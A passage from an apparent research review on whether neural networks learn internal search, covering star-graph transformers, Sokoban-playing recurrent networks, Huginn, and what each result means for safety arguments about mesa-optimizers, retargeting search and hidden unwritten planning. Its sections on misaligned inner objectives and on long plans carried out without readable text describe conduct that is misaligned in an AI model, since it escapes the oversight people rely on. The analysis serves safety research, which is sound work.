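The small transformer solved most puzzles of depth three, but with ten branches it didn't even learn the local rule. Adding layers or attention heads did not help it solve deeper puzzles. Qwen 2.5-7B, which is more than 4,000 times as large, solved the ten-branch puzzles perfectly but also failed at depth four, even with only two branches. Scale helped much more with breadth than with depth. The figure for GPT-5.4 is a lower bound because Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune it.

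A shortage of serial steps doesn't explain these limits. Models fine-tuned on puzzles of depth five could solve some puzzles of depth six, seven and eight, although models trained directly on those depths never did better than guessing. The small transformer failed at depth four despite having eight layers, while Saparov and colleagues' six-layer network could look 20 steps ahead after an easier course of training. The comparison isn't exact, because the two networks differ in other ways, including which tokens each can attend to.

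A better explanation is that a partial strategy earns no reward in these puzzles. A network that correctly traces three of the four steps back from the goal still can't identify the right neighbour of the start, so it scores no better than one that traces none. In chess, by contrast, looking one move further may improve play immediately. When Xu and colleagues trained a model to write out the steps, which gave it feedback on each one, it learned to solve puzzles of depth 20 in 20 training updates.

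The models' mistakes suggest that they work backwards from the goal. On puzzles deeper than those it was trained on, Qwen 2.5-7B usually named a point on the right branch other than the first one. These answers made up 95% of its errors, as we would expect if it stepped back from the goal and ran out of steps before reaching the start. In puzzles with at least three branches that the small transformer could solve, its attention concentrated on the path between goal and start.

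A star graph is a tree, so a network that works backwards through it has only one possible next step at each node. These experiments are good evidence that language models can carry out several dependent steps in one forward pass, but the steps seem to follow a single path. The experiments provide little evidence about whether the models can extend several candidates, and none about whether the models could use scores to choose between them.

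### What theory proves about look-ahead

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, show that merging can in principle give a transformer a long look-ahead. They specify weights for a transformer with $k$ layers, where $k$ is at least 3, that can look

$$L = 1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps ahead. The first layer copies each connection's starting point to where later layers need it. The second gives every point a set with a reach of one. Each of the next $k-3$ layers doubles the reach to a total of $2^{k-3}$, and the last layer uses the sets to choose a move. The extra 1 in the formula is the move itself, since the network checks whether the goal is within reach of the point it would move to.

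The look-ahead is 9 steps with six layers and 129 with ten. With eight layers it would be 33, compared with the depth of three that Xu and colleagues' small transformer learned. However, Ma and Sojoudi set the weights by hand and use vectors whose length grows with the number of points. They prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

Ma and Sojoudi's proof about training covers a simpler task, in which a two-layer transformer writes out a depth-first search one point at a time, turning back at dead ends. They fix the first layer in advance and train only the part of the second layer that determines where attention goes. Every training example uses the same small graph, with its points relabelled in every possible way across the examples, and the starting weights have a matching symmetry. Under these conditions, the network's error on every graph with the same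 number of points shrinks towards zero. In a test on 300 random graphs of 16 points, a simulation of the training eventually produced valid moves in all 64,325 search positions.

The theorem therefore shows that training can produce step-by-step exploration when the network writes down its steps and learns from examples of them. Xu and colleagues studied networks trained without such examples, and Ma and Sojoudi offer no guarantee for those networks.

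The construction with look-ahead also combines two kinds of expansion. Within one forward pass, the reachable sets grow regardless of any score. At the end of the pass, the network checks which neighbours lead to the goal within $L$ steps and moves to one that does, if any does. The next pass considers the neighbours of that point, so the check acts as a score that guides which part of the graph the network explores next.

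### A recurrent network that plays Sokoban

Researchers have found stronger signs of score-guided expansion inside networks that play Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The usual research version has four boxes and four targets on an 8-by-8 grid with walls. Planning ahead helps because the player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level impossible to finish.

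In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that plays this game well. They trained it with rewards for putting boxes on targets and finishing levels, and a small penalty for every step. They gave it no simulator of the game and no search procedure. The network keeps a memory with the same layout as the board. In the standard version, the output of each of the three layers holds 32 values for every square, and a channel is one of those values taken across the whole board.

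Each time a layer runs, it updates every square using the picture of the board, the output of another layer, and its own previous values for that square and the eight around it. Learned gates control how much of the result enters the memory. The layer is convolutional, so it applies the same weights at every square. All three layers run once per tick, and there are three ticks before each move, which allows nine layers of computation in sequence.

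The memory carries over from one move to the next, so a typical 30-move solution allows 270 layers in sequence. The network needs weights for only three of these layers, so it can reuse the same generator and evaluator in every round of search, as a language model with recurrent depth can.

Guez and colleagues found that the network solved more levels if it could run for a while before moving. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy and studied these thinking steps, in which the network receives the same picture repeatedly without acting. Six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and more than 16 lowered it slightly. Levels with long solutions benefited most. In levels that the agent could solve only with thinking steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four moves too early without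 them.

The agent also tends to walk in circles near the start of a level, although each step reduces its reward. Forcing it to take six thinking steps eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained versions that were penalized less for waiting than for moving, waiting replaced many of the circles. While the agent circled, the route represented in its memory grew by about two squares per step, compared with 1.4 at similar times when it was not circling. Training thus seems to have produced circling because it gives the network more time to compute.

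The benefit from extra time is evidence that the network works in steps, but an expansion that ignores scores would also benefit if its routes had not yet reached the targets. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the thinking time a level needed did not correlate with the number of positions A* had to expand, so if the network searches, it doesn't search the way A* does.

### Routes that grow from both ends

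In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of another DRC to predict, for every square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets.

The routes grow as the network runs. In Bush and colleagues' examples, some routes extend forward from a box, others extend backward from a target, and several grow at once. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, or 15 ticks, the arrows became steadily better at predicting its later moves.

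*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) showed that single channels represent the plan, so probes are unnecessary. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent plans to push a box right from that square. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 represent routes like this. Preventing those channels from carrying information from one move to the next cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The larger number of route channels doesn't fully explain this difference, since disrupting a random 37 of them still cut the share by 41.3%.

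The researchers then read the network's weights to see how the routes grow. First, weights that respond to the picture mark a few squares next to the boxes and targets. Other weights, which they call plan extension kernels, copy a high value in the "box right" channel one square to the right, extending a route forward from a box. Matching weights copy it one square to the left, extending a route backward from a target. Weights that connect the channels for different directions let routes turn corners, but they are weaker than the weights for going straight, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue straight. Negative values at walls and targets stop routes from growing too far.

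Because the researchers understood what these weights do, they could predict the effect of changing them. The values fade as a route gets longer, and the network fails on some boards much larger than the ones it was trained on, which were 10 by 10 squares including the outer walls. Making the weights that update the memory 20% stronger let the network solve a version of one puzzle on a 40 by 40 board. The researchers found the same kinds of weights in four more networks they trained from different random starts.

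### Dropping a route that fails

A search guided by scores should also abandon bad routes and try others. Bush and colleagues show examples of this. In one, the agent's arrows first follow an obvious route to a target that turns out to be blocked, then switch to a longer one. In another, the agent changes which target it will push a box to. But the average improvement over 15 ticks doesn't show how common such changes are, because the predictions would also improve if the network only filled in missing parts of routes.

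In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues described how replacement works on a board of 20 by 20 squares. A route growing backward from the target reaches a junction where it can continue straight or turn. Both options become active, but stronger weights make the straight one more active. Channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square, so the straight option suppresses the turn. They call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.

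The straight route then runs into a wall, turns, and runs into another wall. The second wall produces a strong negative value, which the extension weights pass back along the route. Once it has weakened the straight option at the junction, the turn becomes active instead. The network extends the route in the new direction until it meets the route coming from the box.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the competition in a level with two equally good routes. Normally the slightly stronger route suppressed the other within two steps. After they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. Another group of channels holds plans for later moves and isn't subject to this competition, so the network can store a second push from a square that another box has to cross first.

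### Whether scores guide the expansion

In this network, the same value marks a square as part of a route and determines how well that route competes with others. The value's strength is a score in the sense used here because it affects what the network selects. By editing the box-movement channels, the researchers changed the agent's action in 86.3% of the cases they tried.

If strength is the score, the mechanism is score-guided expansion. The network extends the stronger of the two options at the junction, and when that option weakens, it extends the other. This is similar to beam search that keeps only the best continuation, except that this network can return to an option it suppressed earlier.

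In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value. They found no sign of multiple plans at once and no representation of how good each plan was. The later work largely removes this objection, because the scores belong to individual squares and directions, and a probe for one value per plan could easily miss them.

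These scores do not estimate reward. Every step reduces the agent's reward, so an estimate of reward would favour the shorter of two routes to the same target. To test whether the network's values do too, the researchers loaded the memory with two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and one seven, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, which reached the target with a higher value. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one. The agent normally prefers short routes only because they connect sooner. A score this crude can still guide an expansion, just as a poor heuristic can guide A*.

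The main evidence for score-guided expansion is what the weights do. Several interventions also support it, but none is quite the test described earlier, which changes an early candidate's score and checks whether different candidates appear later.

| Intervention | Result | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the short route as unused and add the first step of a longer one | The agent pushed the box along the longer route in 56% to 81% of levels, depending on the layer | The researchers supplied the start of the new route |
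| Remove the connections between two directions | Both routes stayed active | This changes how the network compares scores, not the scores themselves |
| Make negative values at obstacles positive | The route next to the obstacle stayed active in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones | The measure covers the old route, not whether a new one appears |

Bush and colleagues carried out the first of these interventions on 200 specially designed levels. Similar edits with random directions succeeded in 4% to 32% of cases. When they edited the agent's own walking route instead of a box's route, the agent took the longer way in 90% to 99% of levels. These results show that the represented plan controls behaviour, but the new route didn't arise from a changed score alone.

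Taufeeque and colleagues' intervention on obstacles comes closest to the test. On the 20-by-20 board, they made the negative values near the second wall positive and let the network continue. It then tried to connect the two ends of its plan straight through the wall, instead of returning to the junction and finding the working route. Changing the value of a dead end therefore changed which route the network developed afterwards, as the definition requires. They repeated the edit on cases from 512 levels, but measured only whether the neighbouring square stayed in the plan.

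Even the result on the single board has another possible explanation. A negative value at a wall might represent the wall rather than a low score for the route. Making it positive would then remove an obstacle from the network's representation of the board, and breadth-first search would also take a different route if a wall disappeared. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could instead make the change at an open-floor square halfway back to the junction, where the negative value can't represent a wall. If blocking that value kept the network from trying the other branch, the value would be acting as a score.

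An even more direct experiment would be to swap the strengths of two open branches at a junction before the network has extended either very far, then check which branch gains new squares. Until someone does this, score-guided expansion is the best explanation of how the Sokoban network works, and it has considerably more support here than in Leela or the language models that write rhymes.

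## What each threshold changes in claims about learned search

Few of the systems described so far count as searching under every threshold. In the table below, "shown" means the code or experiments establish a pattern, and "suggested" means the evidence fits the pattern but other explanations remain. The table leaves out the scores that an output layer gives to every token or move, because counting them would put almost every network above the lower threshold.

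| System | One round of scoring suffices | Any iterated expansion | Score-guided expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chess program of Ruoss and colleagues | Shown: the code scores every legal move once | Ruled out: the code fixes the list of moves | Ruled out: no score can add a move |
| Leela's policy network | Suggested: moves from two lines affect the choice | Suggested: it represents later moves, though perhaps as one learned pattern | Untested: nobody has swapped the scores of two moves |
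| Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suggested: it represents two endings and can use either | Suggested: over several passes, the ending shapes the words before it | Untested: nobody has re-ranked the endings while keeping both |
| Transformer that traces a path back through a tree | Ruled out for the traced method: each step has one option | Shown: each point comes from the one before, though only one at a time | Ruled out for the traced method: it has no branches to choose between |
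| Graph transformer that merges reachable sets | Suggested: it seems to check each neighbour's set for the goal | Shown: researchers traced the merges behind most answers | Ruled out for the traced method: connections alone decide how the sets grow |
| Sokoban networks | Shown: routes compete, and editing their strength changes the action | Shown: the weights extend routes square by square | Suggested: the weights imply it, but nobody has swapped the strengths of two open branches |

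The entries for the chess program omit its Stockfish check in nearly won games and describe only the program around the network. How the network estimates a move's value within a pass has not been tested against any of the three thresholds.

The chess program is one of the clearest cases of search under the lowest threshold, but it doesn't count as search under the other two. Which classification matters depends on the conclusion being drawn, and the main safety arguments about learned search have different requirements.

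### Changing a network's objective

If researchers could find the measure a network uses to judge its candidates, they could learn its objective and perhaps replace it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) and called it "retargeting the search". Researchers would find the network's own concept of what they want, such as doing what the user intends, then find its search process and point the process at that concept. This would solve what Hubinger and colleagues call the inner alignment problem, the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, but people would still have to choose a good target.

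The proposal requires an evaluator that determines which candidate is selected, and a single round of scoring can provide one. If researchers reversed the sign of all 30 scores in the one-shot chess network, it would play the move that originally scored lowest. If they replaced the scores with estimates of how many pawns the player will keep, it would play the move expected to keep the most pawns.

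A commenter on the proposal objects that most of the selection may happen before the evaluator runs. A model limited to $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and then the outcome depends mainly on which plans it generated. Choosing one plan from $10^{100}$ takes about 332 bits. An evaluator that picks from a million plans supplies about 20 of those bits, and one that picks from ten supplies about three. The generator supplies the rest, and it would still favour plans that suited the old objective. The objection doesn't apply to the chess network, whose list contains every legal move, but it would apply to a system that composes long plans.

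With score-guided expansion, researchers would have more to change, because intermediate scores also determine which candidates the system generates. Another commenter cites Stockfish, whose shortcuts for judging positions are specific to winning. If it had to maximize its number of pawns instead, those shortcuts would misdirect its search and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. For example, straight-line distance helps a route-finder whatever the destination.

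The Sokoban network's scores for routes don't estimate reward, so finding them would not reveal the objective the network was trained on. Researchers can change a network's behaviour through any evaluator that drives selection, but they can read a meaningful objective from it only if its scores also measure something the network consistently pursues.

### Search as a compressed policy

Hubinger and colleagues suggest, based on a toy model, that training favours search when tasks are varied. They also argue that training favours it because search is a compact way to store a complicated policy, as in their maze example. In chess, Go and shogi, a tree search guided by heuristics works in an enormous number of positions. A classifier trained on random noise would gain nothing from compression, because its examples share no structure.

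This argument needs search to replace stored knowledge, which none of the three thresholds guarantees.

Iterated expansion can be less compact than one-shot scoring in a standard transformer, since each round needs its own copy of the weights. One-shot scoring has a similar problem when all the candidates share a token position. *A quick experiment on LMs' inductive biases* credits Fabien Roger with this point. The compression argument therefore most strongly supports scoring candidates at separate positions, where they can share an evaluator, and networks that reuse their layers.

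Ivan Vendrov argues more directly against the compression argument in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). By "search" he means evaluating candidates and returning the best, which is roughly the lower threshold. He thinks the argument relies on the wrong kind of simplicity. The usual measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that does a job, however long the program takes to run. Bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order, is very short by this measure but extremely slow. Human programmers often prefer short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's.

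Vendrov describes training a neural network as choosing the weights for a computation with, say, 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. These limits are the same whether or not the network searches, so any computation it uses to compare candidates is unavailable for running a better policy.

His figures allow five billion operations. If a chess network divided them equally among 30 moves, it could use about 167 million to evaluate each one. Without search, it could use all five billion to recognize the right move directly. Search helps only if judging a move is so much easier than finding one that a thirtieth of the operations is enough. This argument is weaker because candidates can share some of the computation, but iterated expansion also uses serial steps, and only 50 are available.

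Hubinger and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They expected a penalty on running time to disfavour mesa-optimizers, because the training process could work out useful heuristics in advance. They speculated that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. They also noted that training improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a good search algorithm if half of the algorithm is useless. The path-finding networks that failed on star graphs seem to have had this problem, because training did not reward tracing part of a path.

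Vendrov allows several exceptions. The argument doesn't rule out goal-directed control like a thermostat's. Evolution may have favoured short procedures more than training does, because it had to fit the instructions for a brain into a small genome. Search could also do better in domains such as randomized mazes, which have few regularities for a policy to exploit instead.

The clearest evidence for iterated expansion comes from random graphs and Sokoban levels, which are close to this last exception. The evidence is much weaker in chess and ordinary text, where a network can learn many more patterns. We would expect this difference if Vendrov's argument is right, but it could also arise because researchers can check a path through a small graph far more easily than a plan inside a language model.

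### Wentworth's response

*What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022) is Wentworth's reply to Vendrov. Wentworth agrees that generating whole plans and discarding the bad ones is inefficient, but thinks that people and good algorithms rarely search this way. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store starts with the tightest constraint, perhaps a full calendar. They find a free time, then pick a store near wherever they will be.

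With 20 possible times and 12 stores, there are 240 complete plans. Evaluating the times first and then the stores for one chosen time takes 32 checks. A Sokoban player or a route-finder can also save work by solving part of the problem before considering the rest.

The planner also has to choose which part to solve first, and Wentworth describes a general method for this called problem relaxation. The planner drops most of the constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses that solution as a guide to the full one. In a maze, ignoring the walls makes the shortest path a straight line, and A* often uses the length of that line as its estimate when choosing where to search next. Since one method can produce heuristics for many problems, a network wouldn't have to store a separate set for each.

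Search is also recursive. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program can first look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento or San Francisco. One route-finder that accepts any start and destination can handle all of these, and storing it takes less space than storing several specialised ones. Wentworth expects training to favour such a general procedure when problems are varied enough.

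In a comment, Leon Lang asked whether the smaller problems still require a person or program to go through a list of options. For example, a computer that shows which stores are open presumably has to check a database. Wentworth answered that trying options works well once a problem has few dimensions, and that most of the effort goes into reducing the number of dimensions.

Wentworth's defence needs more than one round. The free time determines which stores the planner considers, so an earlier evaluation guides the expansion of a partial plan. A network that scores a complete list once could still benefit from a good heuristic, but it would not reduce the work by solving one part before generating the next. His argument is therefore mostly a case for score-guided expansion, although he defines search by the range of problems it handles rather than by its steps.

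Vendrov conceded in the comments that general methods for producing heuristics are a strong reason to expect something like A* inside trained networks, despite the extra computation, and he added Wentworth's response to his list of caveats. But he pointed out that the recursion argument works only for recurrent architectures, because a standard transformer would have to store the route-finder several times.

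They did not settle whether training favours short descriptions. Wentworth argued that a compact policy leaves more weights free to vary, so it occupies more of the space of possible weights and training is more likely to find it. Vendrov thought that training selects for small weights, which need not mean a short program. He said that if large models really contained short programs, people should be able to shrink GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in 2022 performance fell sharply after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that even a factor of two would mean that half of the directions in weight space were free, which is a lot. He also had unpublished mathematics suggesting that small weights and short descriptions might be nearly the same thing. Vendrov said he would change his mind if that were true.

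### More computation

Another worry is that a system might optimize harder when it gets more computation. Hubinger and colleagues warn that an unintended optimizer could take extreme actions in pursuit of its objective, and a more powerful search can find more extreme actions. This worry applies only if the system has some way to use the additional computation, which need not involve several rounds.

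A one-shot system can use extra compute to score more candidates. If their scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 30 is on average about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9. Each further 1,000-fold increase in the number of candidates improves the best score by less.

Adding rounds can help far more than adding candidates to a single round. Suppose a system scores 30 variations, keeps the best, and repeats this ten times. If each batch spreads as widely around its starting point as the first did, the system ends up about 20 standard deviations above where it began. Scoring 300 candidates in one round would bring it to about 2.9. Gains are rarely this large in real problems, since improvements get harder to find, but an iterated search can keep building on its best candidate so far.

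A trained network may not be able to use extra computation, whether as extra width or extra steps. An ordinary transformer has a fixed width and a fixed number of layers, so a faster computer would only give the same answer sooner. Additional token positions can allow more parallel computation, as with the filler tokens that helped Claude Opus 4.5. The Sokoban network can run for longer before it moves, but this stopped helping beyond a certain point. Researchers can assess this worry by measuring how performance changes with extra width or steps, which is easier than first deciding whether the network searches.

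If the scores are estimates, stronger selection may also favour candidates the evaluator overrates. This can happen whether one round scores a million candidates or many rounds improve a few.

### Long plans that nobody can read

People who worry about long unwritten planning need to know how many dependent steps a system can take without producing readable text. Under the lower threshold, a network can count as searching without taking many such steps. Even a long plan doesn't always need many of them, as the graph transformer's merging shows. Serial depth limits plans whose later parts depend on earlier results in ways the network can't work out in parallel.

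The chain of computation that counts toward depth can extend beyond a forward pass. Sheffield and colleagues would include memories that a model stores as activations and reads later, or hidden states that agents exchange, because both let computation continue without readable text. Text memories and text messages don't add to the depth under their definition, because people can read them.

Low depth doesn't guarantee that people can follow a model's plans. If training gradually garbles the written reasoning, Sheffield and colleagues' measure doesn't change, because it depends on the architecture and on how training began. They accept this limitation so that a developer can calculate the depth before training a model. To rule out hidden planning, a developer would also have to check how well the written reasoning reflects what the model does.

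### Inferring planning from scores

People can mistake evidence of scoring for evidence of planning. A chess network that plays a rook sacrifice that wins five moves later may have scored 30 moves once and given the sacrifice a high score, without planning the win. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) labels one of its example positions "long-term planning". The label is a reasonable description of the move, but any of the four patterns could produce a move like this.

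Cui and Ye (2026) provide a harder case in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*. They studied Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, on 260 four-option multiple-choice questions. They ran the loop 30 times and recorded the probability of each answer after every repetition. Huginn learned to answer after varying numbers of repetitions, so these are the probabilities it would have produced if it had stopped there.

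When asked what starfish are, given that they are not fish, Huginn first spread its probability over all four answers, then favoured "fish", and finally switched to "echinoderm". The leading answer changed in this way in 32% of cases, with each answer leading for at least three repetitions in a row. In 72% of these changes, the abandoned answer was the wrong answer most similar to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance rate of 25%, but their figures for the three wrong answers add up to 100%, so a third seems a fairer comparison. The result is well above both rates.

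Cui and Ye conclude that Huginn searches and backtracks. In a tree search, however, backtracking means returning to an earlier point and exploring a different branch. Here the prompt listed all four answers, and the experiment shows only that their scores changed. Suppose "fish" has a constant score of 2 because it resembles the question, while "echinoderm" starts at 0 and gains 0.2 per repetition as the model retrieves relevant knowledge. After eleven repetitions "echinoderm" leads, although the model has not explored a branch or detected a mistake.

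This explanation also fits their finding that Huginn's probabilities kept changing for 54% more steps when the wrong answers were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated, since closer scores take longer to separate. Cases with a switch were 34% more accurate than those without, but this doesn't show that switching caused the difference, because the questions may have differed in other ways.

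Huginn revises its scores repeatedly, so its behaviour isn't quite one-shot scoring. It may count as search under the lower threshold, but the experiment provides no evidence of expansion. To find such evidence, researchers would need a task in which useful candidates are missing from the prompt and the model has to construct them from earlier ones.

### Inferring the absence of an objective from limited depth

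A network with too few layers for a long search can still have an objective. For example, the agent that learned to go to red objects instead of doors could be a network with very few layers. In a single round of scoring per step, it could represent four possible steps, score each by whether it leads towards something red, and take the highest-scoring one. An explicit measure would then drive its choices, and in a maze with blue doors it would pursue the wrong goal.

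Even a network that never scores candidates may behave as though it had a goal. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which an ideal observer would infer from a network's actions. Every system, even a bottle cap, has a behavioural objective in the trivial sense of behaving as it does. But a network can also acquire a meaningful one by imitation. Vendrov doubts that AlphaZero's policy network searches when it runs without its tree search, but he thinks it might fail in similar ways to a system that does, because it was trained to imitate the results of a search.

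If a network's depth leaves room for only one or two rounds in a pass, it can't carry out a search that needs 20 dependent rounds before it produces any text. We can't infer from this limit whether the network evaluates its options or by what measure.

Recurrent depth weakens even the narrower conclusion, because the number of stored layers no longer limits the number of steps. Huginn has two layers at the start, four that repeat, and two at the end. If each round of search takes eight layers, a single pass through these has room for one round. With 30 repetitions of the middle four, the network runs 124 layers in sequence, enough for 15 rounds. Vendrov's objection to the recursion argument concerned networks without such loops, so it would not fully apply here.

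When the number of repetitions can vary, the limit also depends on how people run the model, so Sheffield and colleagues consider the greatest depth used in practice the most important figure to track. If the reports of looping are correct, a safety argument based on limited depth for a model such as GPT-6 Astra would need the maximum number of repetitions as well as the number of layers. The argument would still establish a limit only on how long the model can search without writing anything down, and researchers would have to look for an evaluator separately.
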